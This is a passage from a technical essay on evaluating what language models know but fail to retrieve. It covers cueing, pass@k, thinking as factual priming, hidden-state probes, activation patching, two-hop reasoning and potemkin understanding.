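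The researchers also let the models reason in writing before answering, 16 times per question and without a cue. At least one of the 16 attempts was right for 77% of the 8B model's cue-recoverable errors, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. The cue and the reasoning tend to succeed on the same questions. This is hard to explain if the cue only makes guessing easier, unless those questions are also the easiest to guess. But the cue also corrected 34% of the errors that the 70B model never corrected in 16 attempts at reasoning. Those facts may be especially hard to retrieve, or the model may have guessed them from the cue.

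In the most careful test, the researchers paired questions whose answers were of the same type, such as a person or a place, and tried the first token of both answers on each question. If one answer is Paris and the other London, each question gets "P" once and "L" once. Each token is therefore the right start for one question and a wrong start for the other, so it doesn't matter if some tokens are easy to complete whatever the question. The researchers looked at pairs in which the model gave the two starts about equal probability, and used only questions for which the right start wasn't among the model's own candidates.

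If the token only supplied information, a model should complete a right start and a wrong one with equal confidence. Confidence here means how strongly the model's probabilities favour particular next tokens. The four models tested changed their answers about equally often in response to either start, but they completed the right one more confidently on 60–67% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

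This preference is real but modest. Suppose a model recognises the right start on a share r of the questions and favours it by chance on half of the rest. It then prefers the right start on r + (1 − r)/2 of the questions, so a preference of 60–67% corresponds to an r of 20–33%. On this simple reading, the models recognised the right start for a minority of these questions, which were the hardest in the set.

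A model may also recognise the start of an answer without knowing the fact. Questions about a Japanese novelist and a Swedish novelist can both ask for a person, but a model could complete "Yama" more confidently for the Japanese one just because it knows what Japanese names look like. Matching on finer types, such as cities instead of places, reduced the preference only slightly in Llama 3.1 8B, from 72% of pairs to 69%, but separating cities from countries wouldn't remove a clue such as nationality.

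Models rarely find the right start to an answer unaided, even when they can recognise it. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B the most probable token beginning with each of the 26 letters and ten digits, let it complete all 36, and used its own probabilities to choose among the results. At least one of the 36 was correct for 64% of questions, but the chosen answer was correct for only 52%, compared with 50% when the model simply answered. The model can often tell the right start from an arbitrary wrong one, but when its own first character was wrong, it completed the right one more confidently than its own in only 40% of cases. A user who half remembers the answer may still get it from the model by supplying the beginning.

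### Ten guesses at four options

More attempts at the same question bring in no outside information, so any knowledge behind a right answer must come from the model. But the model can also get the answer right by luck. Researchers usually report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This measure is also central to a dispute over reinforcement learning.

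An evaluator doesn't know p, and inserting the observed success rate gives estimates that are consistently too low, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, point out. They instead sample n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the share of all sets of k answers that contain no correct one. Suppose a model gives ten answers, two of them correct, and we want pass@3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 sets of three answers, of which C(8, 3) = 56 contain only wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 ≈ 0.53. Inserting the observed rate of 0.2 into the first formula would instead give 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49. For a whole test, the evaluator averages pass@k over all the questions.

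The estimate can be accurate without showing whether the model knows the answer, because a lucky guess counts as a success. A model that guesses blindly among four options has a 1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a k (the number of attempts) between 2 and 32, since a larger k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck. That range is sensible for problems with many possible answers, but with four options, a blind guesser has a 44% chance of success in just two attempts.

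Questions without listed options can have the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) used a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every one at least once. But 100 random guesses among 30 values would have a 97% chance of including the right answer. More generally, if each attempt has any chance of being right, pass@k approaches 100% as k grows.

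Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting *Cover@τ*, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of attempts succeed. On a broader selection of mathematics problems, the same Qwen model solved 14.9% at τ = 0.2 but only 1.1% at τ = 0.8. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 100, about 95% of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.03, so pass@100 mostly measures the share of problems that the model solves at least very occasionally.

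Requiring a high success rate is useful to someone who wants to rely on the model, but it is less suitable for finding unretrieved knowledge, since a fact that comes out once in 50 attempts may still be in the weights. To find such knowledge, we should compare the model's success rate with the rate it would achieve without it. On a four-option question, 27 correct answers in 100 is consistent with guessing, but guessing would produce 40 or more in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. When the answer is a rare surname, two correct answers in 100 might be convincing.

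But models seldom guess evenly. One might favour option B, or the most famous person who fits the question. A model that always chose B would score 100% on a question whose answer was B. The evaluator can deal with a preference for one option by shuffling the options between attempts. For open questions, she can ask about an invented subject, as with the country singer.

It is simpler to choose questions that are hard to guess. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons for this reason. Long proofs and computer programs are good choices if the evaluator checks all of the work, because a model is very unlikely to write one correctly by luck. However, pass@k uses the answer key to find the successful attempt, and a user without the key has to recognise it some other way.

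### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking doesn't bring in outside information either, unless the model has a search tool. It helps with long calculations because the model can write down intermediate results, but it also helps with questions that seem to have no intermediate steps, such as who somebody married.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose thinking they could switch on and off without changing the weights. Each model answered 2,000 questions 100 times with thinking on and 100 times with it off. Half were difficult factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified, and half were questions from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates. They used only four kinds of question from EntityQuestions, all with many possible answers: who wrote a book, who is married to a person, which company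 makes a product, and which label represents a musician.

Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k. If thinking had only made models more consistent at giving answers they could already find occasionally, the curves with and without thinking should have converged as k grew. Thinking might also have made the guesses more varied, which would raise pass@k without improving recall. Using questions that are hard to guess limits this possibility, and Calderon and colleagues ruled out variety as the main reason for similar gains in the thinking models they tested.

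The gain also doesn't seem to come from breaking complex questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, and the gain was no larger on the questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps, though this comparison is rough because there were few of those. Gekhman and colleagues ran two sets of experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash to find out what thinking contributes.

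They first tested whether extra computation helps by itself. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so any text before the answer, even meaningless text, gives it more computation to use. They call this a *computational buffer*. They replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

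Writing the sentence once helped consistently less than repeating it. Both versions used the model's thinking mode, so the difference between them can't be explained by the model simply doing better in that mode, perhaps because it had more training in it. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

With its real thinking, the model reached about 28% and 57% on slightly smaller versions of the two sets, so filler accounts for most of the gain on a single attempt. But when the results for 1 to 100 attempts were combined, no amount of filler matched real thinking. The content of the thinking must therefore also help, apparently more with answers that the model rarely finds.

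That content was mostly related facts, lists of possible answers and plans for searches the model couldn't carry out. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall, which they call *factual priming*. They extracted the facts from the model's thinking and removed any that repeated the question or stated its answer. With thinking switched off and the remaining facts in the prompt, the model did considerably better than with filler of the same length. With thinking mode on and the facts in place of its thinking, it did as well on EntityQuestions as with its full thinking.

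Their filter left in facts that mentioned the answer in some other connection, so a fact could still work as a cue by suggesting the right name. To check this, they removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The gain shrank, so the mentions had contributed to it, but the remaining facts still worked considerably better than filler. Where a mention did help, the model had at least produced it itself, whereas it was given the first token in the cueing experiments.

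Thinking can also lead the model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was true, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions might cause both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. For each question, they plotted the success rate of attempts with false facts against the rate of attempts with only true ones. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. These slopes may overstate the effect, because some rates came from as few as ten attempts, and random error in the rates on the horizontal axis flattens such a line even if false facts do no harm. It is still plausible that some failures with thinking on come from a false step and not from a missing fact.

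### Recalled or worked out?

A model that answers correctly after reasoning may have derived the answer from other facts instead of retrieving a stored one, as a person might work out someone's age from their year of birth.

In one of Gekhman and colleagues' own examples, reasoning may have helped the model either recall the answer or work it out. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking named Jitari Malla. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off and supplied the facts from that reasoning, leaving out the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. The model again answered correctly. When they supplied filler instead, it named the seventh king. *Thinking to recall*, a summary for general readers (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026), describes the first nine kings as a warm-up that makes the tenth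 easier to recall. But the model may never have stored that Birendra was tenth, only that he succeeded the ninth king, and reached the answer by counting.

Models can also reach an answer by a shortcut. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it knows where she was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. They examined 1,209 facts that earlier research had treated as recalled because GPT-2 XL, an early language model, completed them correctly. The model had probably used a shortcut for 510 of them, and 365 were so obscure that it was unlikely to have memorised them.

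To collect clear examples of shortcuts, Saynova and colleagues used invented people. If a model is confident about where such a person was born, it can't be recalling the fact, so it must be relying on the name or the wording. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the question. An answer qualified as a clear example of recall only if it was correct and confident, the fact was well known, and their tests found no shortcut. They judged how well known a fact was by Wikipedia page views, a rough measure that Calderon and colleagues also used. Their method is therefore better at finding clear examples than at classifying any particular answer.

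An evaluator can make derivation less likely by choosing facts that nothing else implies. For example, a writer's nationality can often be inferred from other facts about her, but her husband's name usually can't. The evaluator can also require an immediate answer, as the encoding tasks in WikiProfile do. Calderon and colleagues consider recall the simpler explanation when thinking is on and the question needs only one step. That is reasonable for facts such as the name of a spouse or bassist, but less so for facts that involve numbers.

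She can also test whether the facts in the thinking are enough to imply the answer by replacing all the names with invented ones and asking the same question about the altered facts. If a model can still answer, the original answer could have been derived from those facts. For Nepal, a list of nine invented kings wouldn't identify the tenth, so Gemini must have recalled Birendra, even if it worked out his number by counting. As with the reverse questions, the difference between recalling and deriving matters if she wants to know whether that particular fact is in the weights, but not if she only wants to know whether the model can produce the answer.

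### How much a right answer is worth

Bayes' theorem gives the weight of a right answer that a model reached with help:

odds after the answer = odds before × P(right with this help | has the knowledge) / P(right with this help | lacks the knowledge)

The table applies this to a few invented cases. In each, the evaluator initially thinks the model is equally likely to have the knowledge or to lack it.

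| Help | Right if it has the knowledge | Right if it lacks it | Probability that it has it, after a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts at a four-option question | 99% | 94% | 51% |
| The first token of a large city's name | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Thinking, for the name of an obscure writer's husband | 40% | 0.1% | over 99% |

Thinking is the least reliable kind of help in this table, because it fails more often than it succeeds even when the model has the knowledge. But its successes are the strongest evidence that the model has the knowledge, because a model that lacked it would almost never arrive at the husband's name. A failure would be only weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, lowering the probability that it has it from 50% to about 38%.

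The evaluator can measure how often a model that lacks the knowledge would still produce the answer by asking about events after the model's training ended, as she could for the WikiProfile passages. For first-token cueing, she would give the model the first token of the name of somebody who won an election after that date and see how often it completes the name. If it succeeds on 30% of such questions, some of the cue-recoverable errors are probably lucky completions too. She could then estimate how many of those errors are recall failures, but she couldn't be certain which ones.

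When a cue supplies the knowledge needed, such as the base-rate formula, a model that lacked that knowledge can be almost as likely to answer correctly as one that already had it. A right answer is then hardly any evidence that the model had the knowledge before.

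## Can a model's internal states show what it knows?

Help that gets a model to produce an answer may also have supplied part of it. An evaluator with access to the model's internal states can avoid this problem by reading them instead of giving help.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, usually several thousand long, for every token. Researchers call this list the *hidden state* or the *activations* at that point. An *internal probe* is a small classifier trained to extract information from these numbers, such as whether a proposed answer is correct.

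### Training a probe

The evaluator first collects questions with right and wrong answers. She runs the model on each question followed by one of its answers, and records the hidden state h at the last token in one layer. She then looks for a list of weights w and a constant b that make

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. The model's own weights don't change. She repeats this for every layer, uses some spare questions to choose the best layer, and tests the finished probe on new questions. The new questions have to be about different facts, because otherwise the probe could do well by remembering answers from its own training. A common measure of success is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

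Much of the interest in reading knowledge this way goes back to Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, who trained a probe without telling it which answers were right. They turned each yes/no question into two statements, one for each answer, and had the probe assign them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training then minimised

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

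The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The probe could meet this condition by giving both statements a probability of one half, so the second term stops it from doing that.

The two statements differ in other properties besides truth. A probe that tracked which answer some character in the text believes would satisfy both terms just as well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) objects that the most prominent remaining difference between the statements need not be the knowledge the researchers are looking for. Training with labelled answers, as in the procedure above, avoids some of this ambiguity.

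### Ranking answers from the inside

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models hold more factual knowledge internally than they express. They measured knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer gets the higher score:

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

K depends on where the scores come from. *External* scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or the probability of the word "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. The *internal* score came from a linear probe like the one above. Gekhman and colleagues trained it mostly on questions that the model had answered correctly, since a probe can't learn to detect knowledge from hidden states for facts the model doesn't know.

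One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, so the question is harder than it looks. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
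| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. If the answers are ranked by the probability of generating them, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K = 3/8. If they are ranked by the probability of "True", "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" ranks above two, so K = 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so K = 1. But K depends only on the order of the scores, and the probe gave even its top-ranked answer less than a 50% chance of being correct and put "Volvo" only 0.015 above "BMW Group".

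The study covered three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. The probe's K was significantly higher than the best external K for every model on every kind of question. It was 40% higher on average, so an external K of 0.50 would correspond to a probe's K of 0.70. The average gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

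For each question, the candidate answers were 1,000 samples from the model plus the reference answer. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. The probe can't simply have picked the answers the model was most likely to generate, because the model gave these reference answers almost no probability. But the probe could have ranked some of them first by chance. A random score would put the right answer above four wrong ones one time in five, but almost never above a hundred. The result is therefore most convincing for questions on which the model produced many different wrong answers.

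Ranking also tests recognition rather than recall. Even 1,000 attempts is a limited search, because Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. If so, the probe has found an unretrieved fact. If no reasonable prompt can bring it out, the model has encoded the fact but does not possess the ability to answer, under the definition of possession used here.

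### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech from hidden states. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random part of speech, which it keeps throughout training and testing. There is no grammar to find, so the probe has to memorise which label goes with which word. The difference in accuracy is the probe's *selectivity*:

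selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached about 94% accuracy on real part-of-speech labels and 74% on random ones. The difference, about 20 points, is the probe's selectivity. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe found relevant structure or exploited something else. *Probing via Prompting* disputes that the random-label control isolates the probe's contribution, because the hidden states may themselves make random labels easier to learn.

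Testing a factual probe on new facts reduces the worry that it has only memorised words. The bigger risk is that the probe relies on something right answers have in common that is also visible in the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in mathematical reasoning by Qwen3 models. The probe predicted whether a line of reasoning would end in the right answer with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier given only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.77 for the 8B model. The researchers had decided beforehand to count a probe as using information in the hidden states only if it led by at least 0.05, and this probe's lead was smaller.

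A model's hidden states can contain information that the model doesn't use. Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested for this with a method called *amnesic probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the direction the probe relied on from the hidden states, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the property. They then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words, compared with removing the same number of random directions. The probe's accuracy on a property was a poor predictor of how much removing that property worsened the model's predictions.

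### Changing the internal state

A stronger test is to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. In *activation patching*, researchers save a hidden state from one run of the model and insert it into another run. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) applies this method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and common-sense questions.

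They ran each question twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the answer. From the reasoning run, they saved the hidden state at every generated token in a late layer. They then inserted these states one at a time at the end of the answer-only prompt and let the model continue. A state counted as "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and as "failed" if it didn't. For each question, they averaged the recovering states and subtracted half the average of the failed ones to get a direction in the space of possible hidden states. They then ran the answer-only prompt again, rotating its last hidden state to point in that direction before the model wrote anything.

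Average accuracy on the answer-only prompt rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning reached 69% and 77%, and used more than ten times as many tokens. The weights stayed the same, so the change in the hidden state must have caused the improvement.

These figures probably overstate what the models could work out, because the researchers needed the answer key to label the states and had around 200 states per question to choose from. If the answer is "yes", any state that pushes the model towards "yes" counts as recovering, even if it reflects no reasoning. The directions do seem able to push the model towards particular answers. When the researchers rotated the state towards the average of the failed ones, Llama's accuracy dropped to 9%. Eight of the 25 tasks have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed on those and got everything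 else wrong would still average 16%. Unless Llama often gave no usable answer, the rotation was pushing it towards wrong answers.

The arithmetic results are harder to explain this way. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 9% to about 85%, as high as with full reasoning. It wrote out short calculations, using 39 tokens on average instead of 179. A single hidden state might carry a number but probably not a whole worked solution, so the model must have done much of the calculation itself.

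A control with wrong answers would help to separate the two effects. The researchers could pick a wrong answer as the target, label the states by whether they produce it, and build a direction in the same way. If the model reached wrong targets as often as right ones, the directions would mainly be supplying answers, much like the first token of an answer in a cueing experiment. The directions don't work as a general instruction to think harder, since the average direction for a task left accuracy about unchanged. Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried to predict a question's direction from the answer-only prompt, without the answer key, and gained nothing.

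An earlier study has a similar weakness. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, found that for 99.5% of problems, at least one patch produced the right answer. With many positions and layers to try, this measure is close to pass@k with a very large k. The share of patches that succeed is more informative, and was usually higher when the original reasoning had ended correctly.

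### When a probe finds nothing

A probe can fail because the information is missing, but also because the evaluator looked at the wrong layer or token, had too few examples, or used a linear probe on information that isn't arranged linearly. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's tests on questions about cause and effect, for example, a probe could barely distinguish Qwen's recovering states from its failed ones (AUROC 0.52), yet directions built from those same states raised accuracy from 56% to 86%. Whatever information the directions carried, the states differed in a way that affected the model's accuracy and that the probe missed.

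Two probes can also disagree about the same states. Subhnil and colleagues wanted to distinguish three kinds of reasoning failure. To define them, they had the model continue its reasoning from many different points, usually eight or sixteen times from each. If the model almost never reached the right answer, even from the start, they called the failure a *capability gap*. If the model could still succeed from every point they tested, they called the failure a *near miss*. In the remaining cases, the model had a reasonable chance at first but lost it at a particular step.

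A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right often missed these failures. For the 8B model, it rated the reasoning as probably correct in 47% of near misses and 81% of attempts ruined by a single step. It scored a randomly chosen ruined attempt above a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time. A second probe, which used the same hidden states but different labels and a different training procedure, did so only 40% of the time, reversing the order. The order therefore depended on how the researchers trained the probe, and neither result can be taken as the model's own assessment of its mistakes. None of the individual probes located the ruinous step better than a rule based only on the length of the reasoning.

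### Where a chain of two facts breaks

Some failures need a more specific explanation than a missing or unretrieved fact. In *latent two-hop reasoning*, a model combines two facts without writing down the intermediate step. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

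The researchers invented 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, training also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts. The models recalled those facts perfectly and could usually combine them in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

One possible reason is that the two facts are stored in the wrong order. A model runs through its layers once for each token, so it has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If the facts were stored in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order. Balesni and colleagues forced the order by training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but accuracy stayed near chance. Training a middle layer to represent the spouse didn't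 help either.

The models could combine two invented facts if both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, so this failure does not show that they lacked the skill altogether. They could also often combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, for example, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial set-ups can produce spurious failures like the one with two invented facts, while questions about real people can produce spurious successes if the model remembers the combined answer from training.

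Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced a similar failure inside a small eight-layer model they trained from scratch on symbols. The model learned each individual fact, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop questions during training. It failed on new questions whenever it had seen the second fact only on its own.

By the fifth layer, the model had correctly computed the intermediate entity, the equivalent of Hay. The failure occurred in the layers above. When the model learns a single fact, its lower layers retrieve the answer and its upper layers only pass it on. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to retrieve the second fact from a hidden state, which they had never learned to do for these facts. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on the same single facts, presented as hidden states, without any two-hop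 questions. Accuracy on the questions that the model had failed improved substantially, which is good evidence for the diagnosis in this model. Larger models trained on ordinary text may fail for other reasons.

Putting both facts in the prompt removes the need for storage and shows whether a model can combine them at all. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) did this with three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, mostly scored about 33%, no better than guessing. The best reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Since the facts were in the prompt, these models seem to have largely lacked the skill of combining them. The result is weak evidence about the many current models that have had far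 more training.

### Failing to see or failing to know

Questions about pictures add another possible cause of error. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, may get "Where is this insect native to?" wrong because it doesn't recognise the insect or because it can't say where the insect lives. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) separated these cases with a series of tests on four open models in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*.

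The researchers first asked the model whether the picture showed the correct species, person or place, then repeated the question with three wrong names. The model had to get all four right, which random yes-or-no guessing would achieve only about 6% of the time. If it passed but had answered the original question wrongly, they asked that question again with the name included. They classed the fact as "unrecallable" from the picture if the model now answered correctly, and as "unknown" if it didn't.

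On questions about plants and animals, 51–64% of all cases were unknown facts, 13–21% were unrecallable facts, and 6–26% were failures of recognition. "Unknown" is too strong a word for the largest group. A model that fails one question naming the insect may still answer another, and many of these facts may be unretrieved.

Vo and colleagues then trained probes to predict the diagnosis before the model had written anything. The probes predicted fairly well whether the model would recognise the subject, averaging 86.7 out of 100 compared with 74.5 for random guessing. They could barely tell unknown facts from unrecallable ones, scoring 53.5 compared with 49.8 for random guessing. The labels may partly explain this, because if many "unknown" facts are also in the model's weights, the two groups don't differ much.

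The researchers used the probes to choose a remedy for each question, such as naming the subject or supplying the missing fact, and accuracy rose by 31–39 points. This gain is useful but doesn't confirm the diagnoses, because GPT-5 provided much of the help, and supplying a fact can correct an answer whatever caused the error. A comparison with randomly chosen remedies would show how much the diagnoses contributed. Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) also match remedies to probes' diagnoses in *See, Think, Use*. They give the model more visual detail if it failed to see something, let it reason step by step if it failed to think, and have it locate the relevant object first if it failed to use what it saw.

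### What an outsider can do

An evaluator must read a model's hidden states to train a probe, and patching also requires changing them while the model runs. She can do both if she has the weights, but companies with closed models usually let outsiders see only the text their models produce. She also needs reliable answers to her questions and a lot of computing time. Mehrafarin and Konstas used about 8,000 GPU hours for two small models, including preliminary experiments.

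Without this access, she can have the model continue a familiar passage or, if she can write the beginning of its reply, use the cueing method in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. She can also ask the model whether a proposed answer is correct. The probability of "True" was the best external score in every comparison in *Inside-Out*. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, she can estimate this one by asking many times and counting how often the model answers "True". This is still a recognition test, so she should include plausible wrong answers and check whether the right one scores highest.

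She shouldn't assume that the gap between internal and external knowledge is as large in a closed model as in an open one, since it varied widely even among three models of similar size. A better option is for the developer to run her probes on its own computers. She could then choose the test questions, require a text-only comparison and a control task, and withhold the correct answers until she has the scores.

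## Why does a model that can state a concept apply it wrongly?

Misapplication covers several kinds of mistake, such as Model C's confusion of two probabilities. Some failures that look like misapplication are something else.

### Three errors that look alike

The right answer to the earlier disease question is about 9%. A model makes a *selection error* if it picks the wrong concept. For example, it might calculate how often the test is right overall, which is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.91 ≈ 91%. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't answer the question. A model makes a *boundary error* if it picks the right concept but is wrong about what the concept covers or when it applies. For example, it might use the 1% base rate for a woman whose doctor ordered the test because she had symptoms, although the disease is more common among such women. A *slip* is a mistake in carrying out a rule that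 the model understands, such as calculating 0.99 × 0.09 as 0.891, which leads to an answer of 1%.

A selection error is, strictly speaking, a retrieval failure, because the model doesn't recall the right concept. To detect it, the evaluator can ask which concept the problem needs without asking for a solution, then name the right one and see whether the model solves the problem. To detect a boundary error, she can have the model classify pairs of cases that differ in one feature and need no calculation, such as a patient with symptoms and one without. A model with a wrong boundary should misclassify the same cases every time. To detect a slip, she can repeat the question, then give the model a calculator for the arithmetic. Slips should occur on some attempts but not others, and mostly disappear with the calculator.

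Current models still make boundary errors on difficult physics. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a question about a projectile that explodes in flight. While all the fragments are in the air, their centre of mass follows the path the whole projectile would have taken. All four attempts applied this principle to the places where the fragments landed. But fragments can land at different times, so their landing places don't describe the system at any one moment, and applying the principle to them needs a further assumption. The same question with fragments that all land together would be a good contrasting case.

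Not every repeated error is a boundary error. Another question asked for the sum of three symmetry factors, which are numbers attached to diagrams in quantum physics. All four attempts found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, but gave the sum of their reciprocals, about 0.09, instead of 192. A random slip is unlikely to recur four times. Physicists usually divide a diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor, so the model may have given the quantity that such questions normally ask for. The evaluator could check this by having the model list the factors and then asking for their sum in a separate message.

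### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, studied models that define a concept correctly and then fail to use it. They start by asking why exams work for people. A few exam questions are enough to test whether someone understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways.

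They define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function f that assigns 1 to every valid statement or example and 0 to every invalid one. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of questions for which the following holds:

if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, and others accept any three-line poem. Asking whether a particular 5-8-5 poem is a haiku would then be enough to test a person's understanding, because only someone who understands the concept would say no. But a model might reject that poem and also reject every haiku about machines, so it would pass the test without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*,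 after the sham façades of Potemkin villages.

They conclude that tests made for people are valid for models if models can misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the keystone questions only need to catch every misunderstanding that models actually have, including those that no person shares.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" looked for potemkins, cases where a model can define a concept but not apply it correctly. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers counted its errors on three tasks: classifying examples, generating an example under given constraints, and editing an example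 so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

| Task | Published "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ for classification because the researchers doubled those error rates. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so after doubling, an error rate of 1 corresponds to guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling inflates the numbers and makes them harder to read. However, the post halves all three rates, when only classification had been doubled. The detailed results confirm that the generation rates were not doubled, since GPT-4o's rate for the nine game theory concepts is 0.78, or seven failures out of nine, and halving it would give three and a half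 failures.

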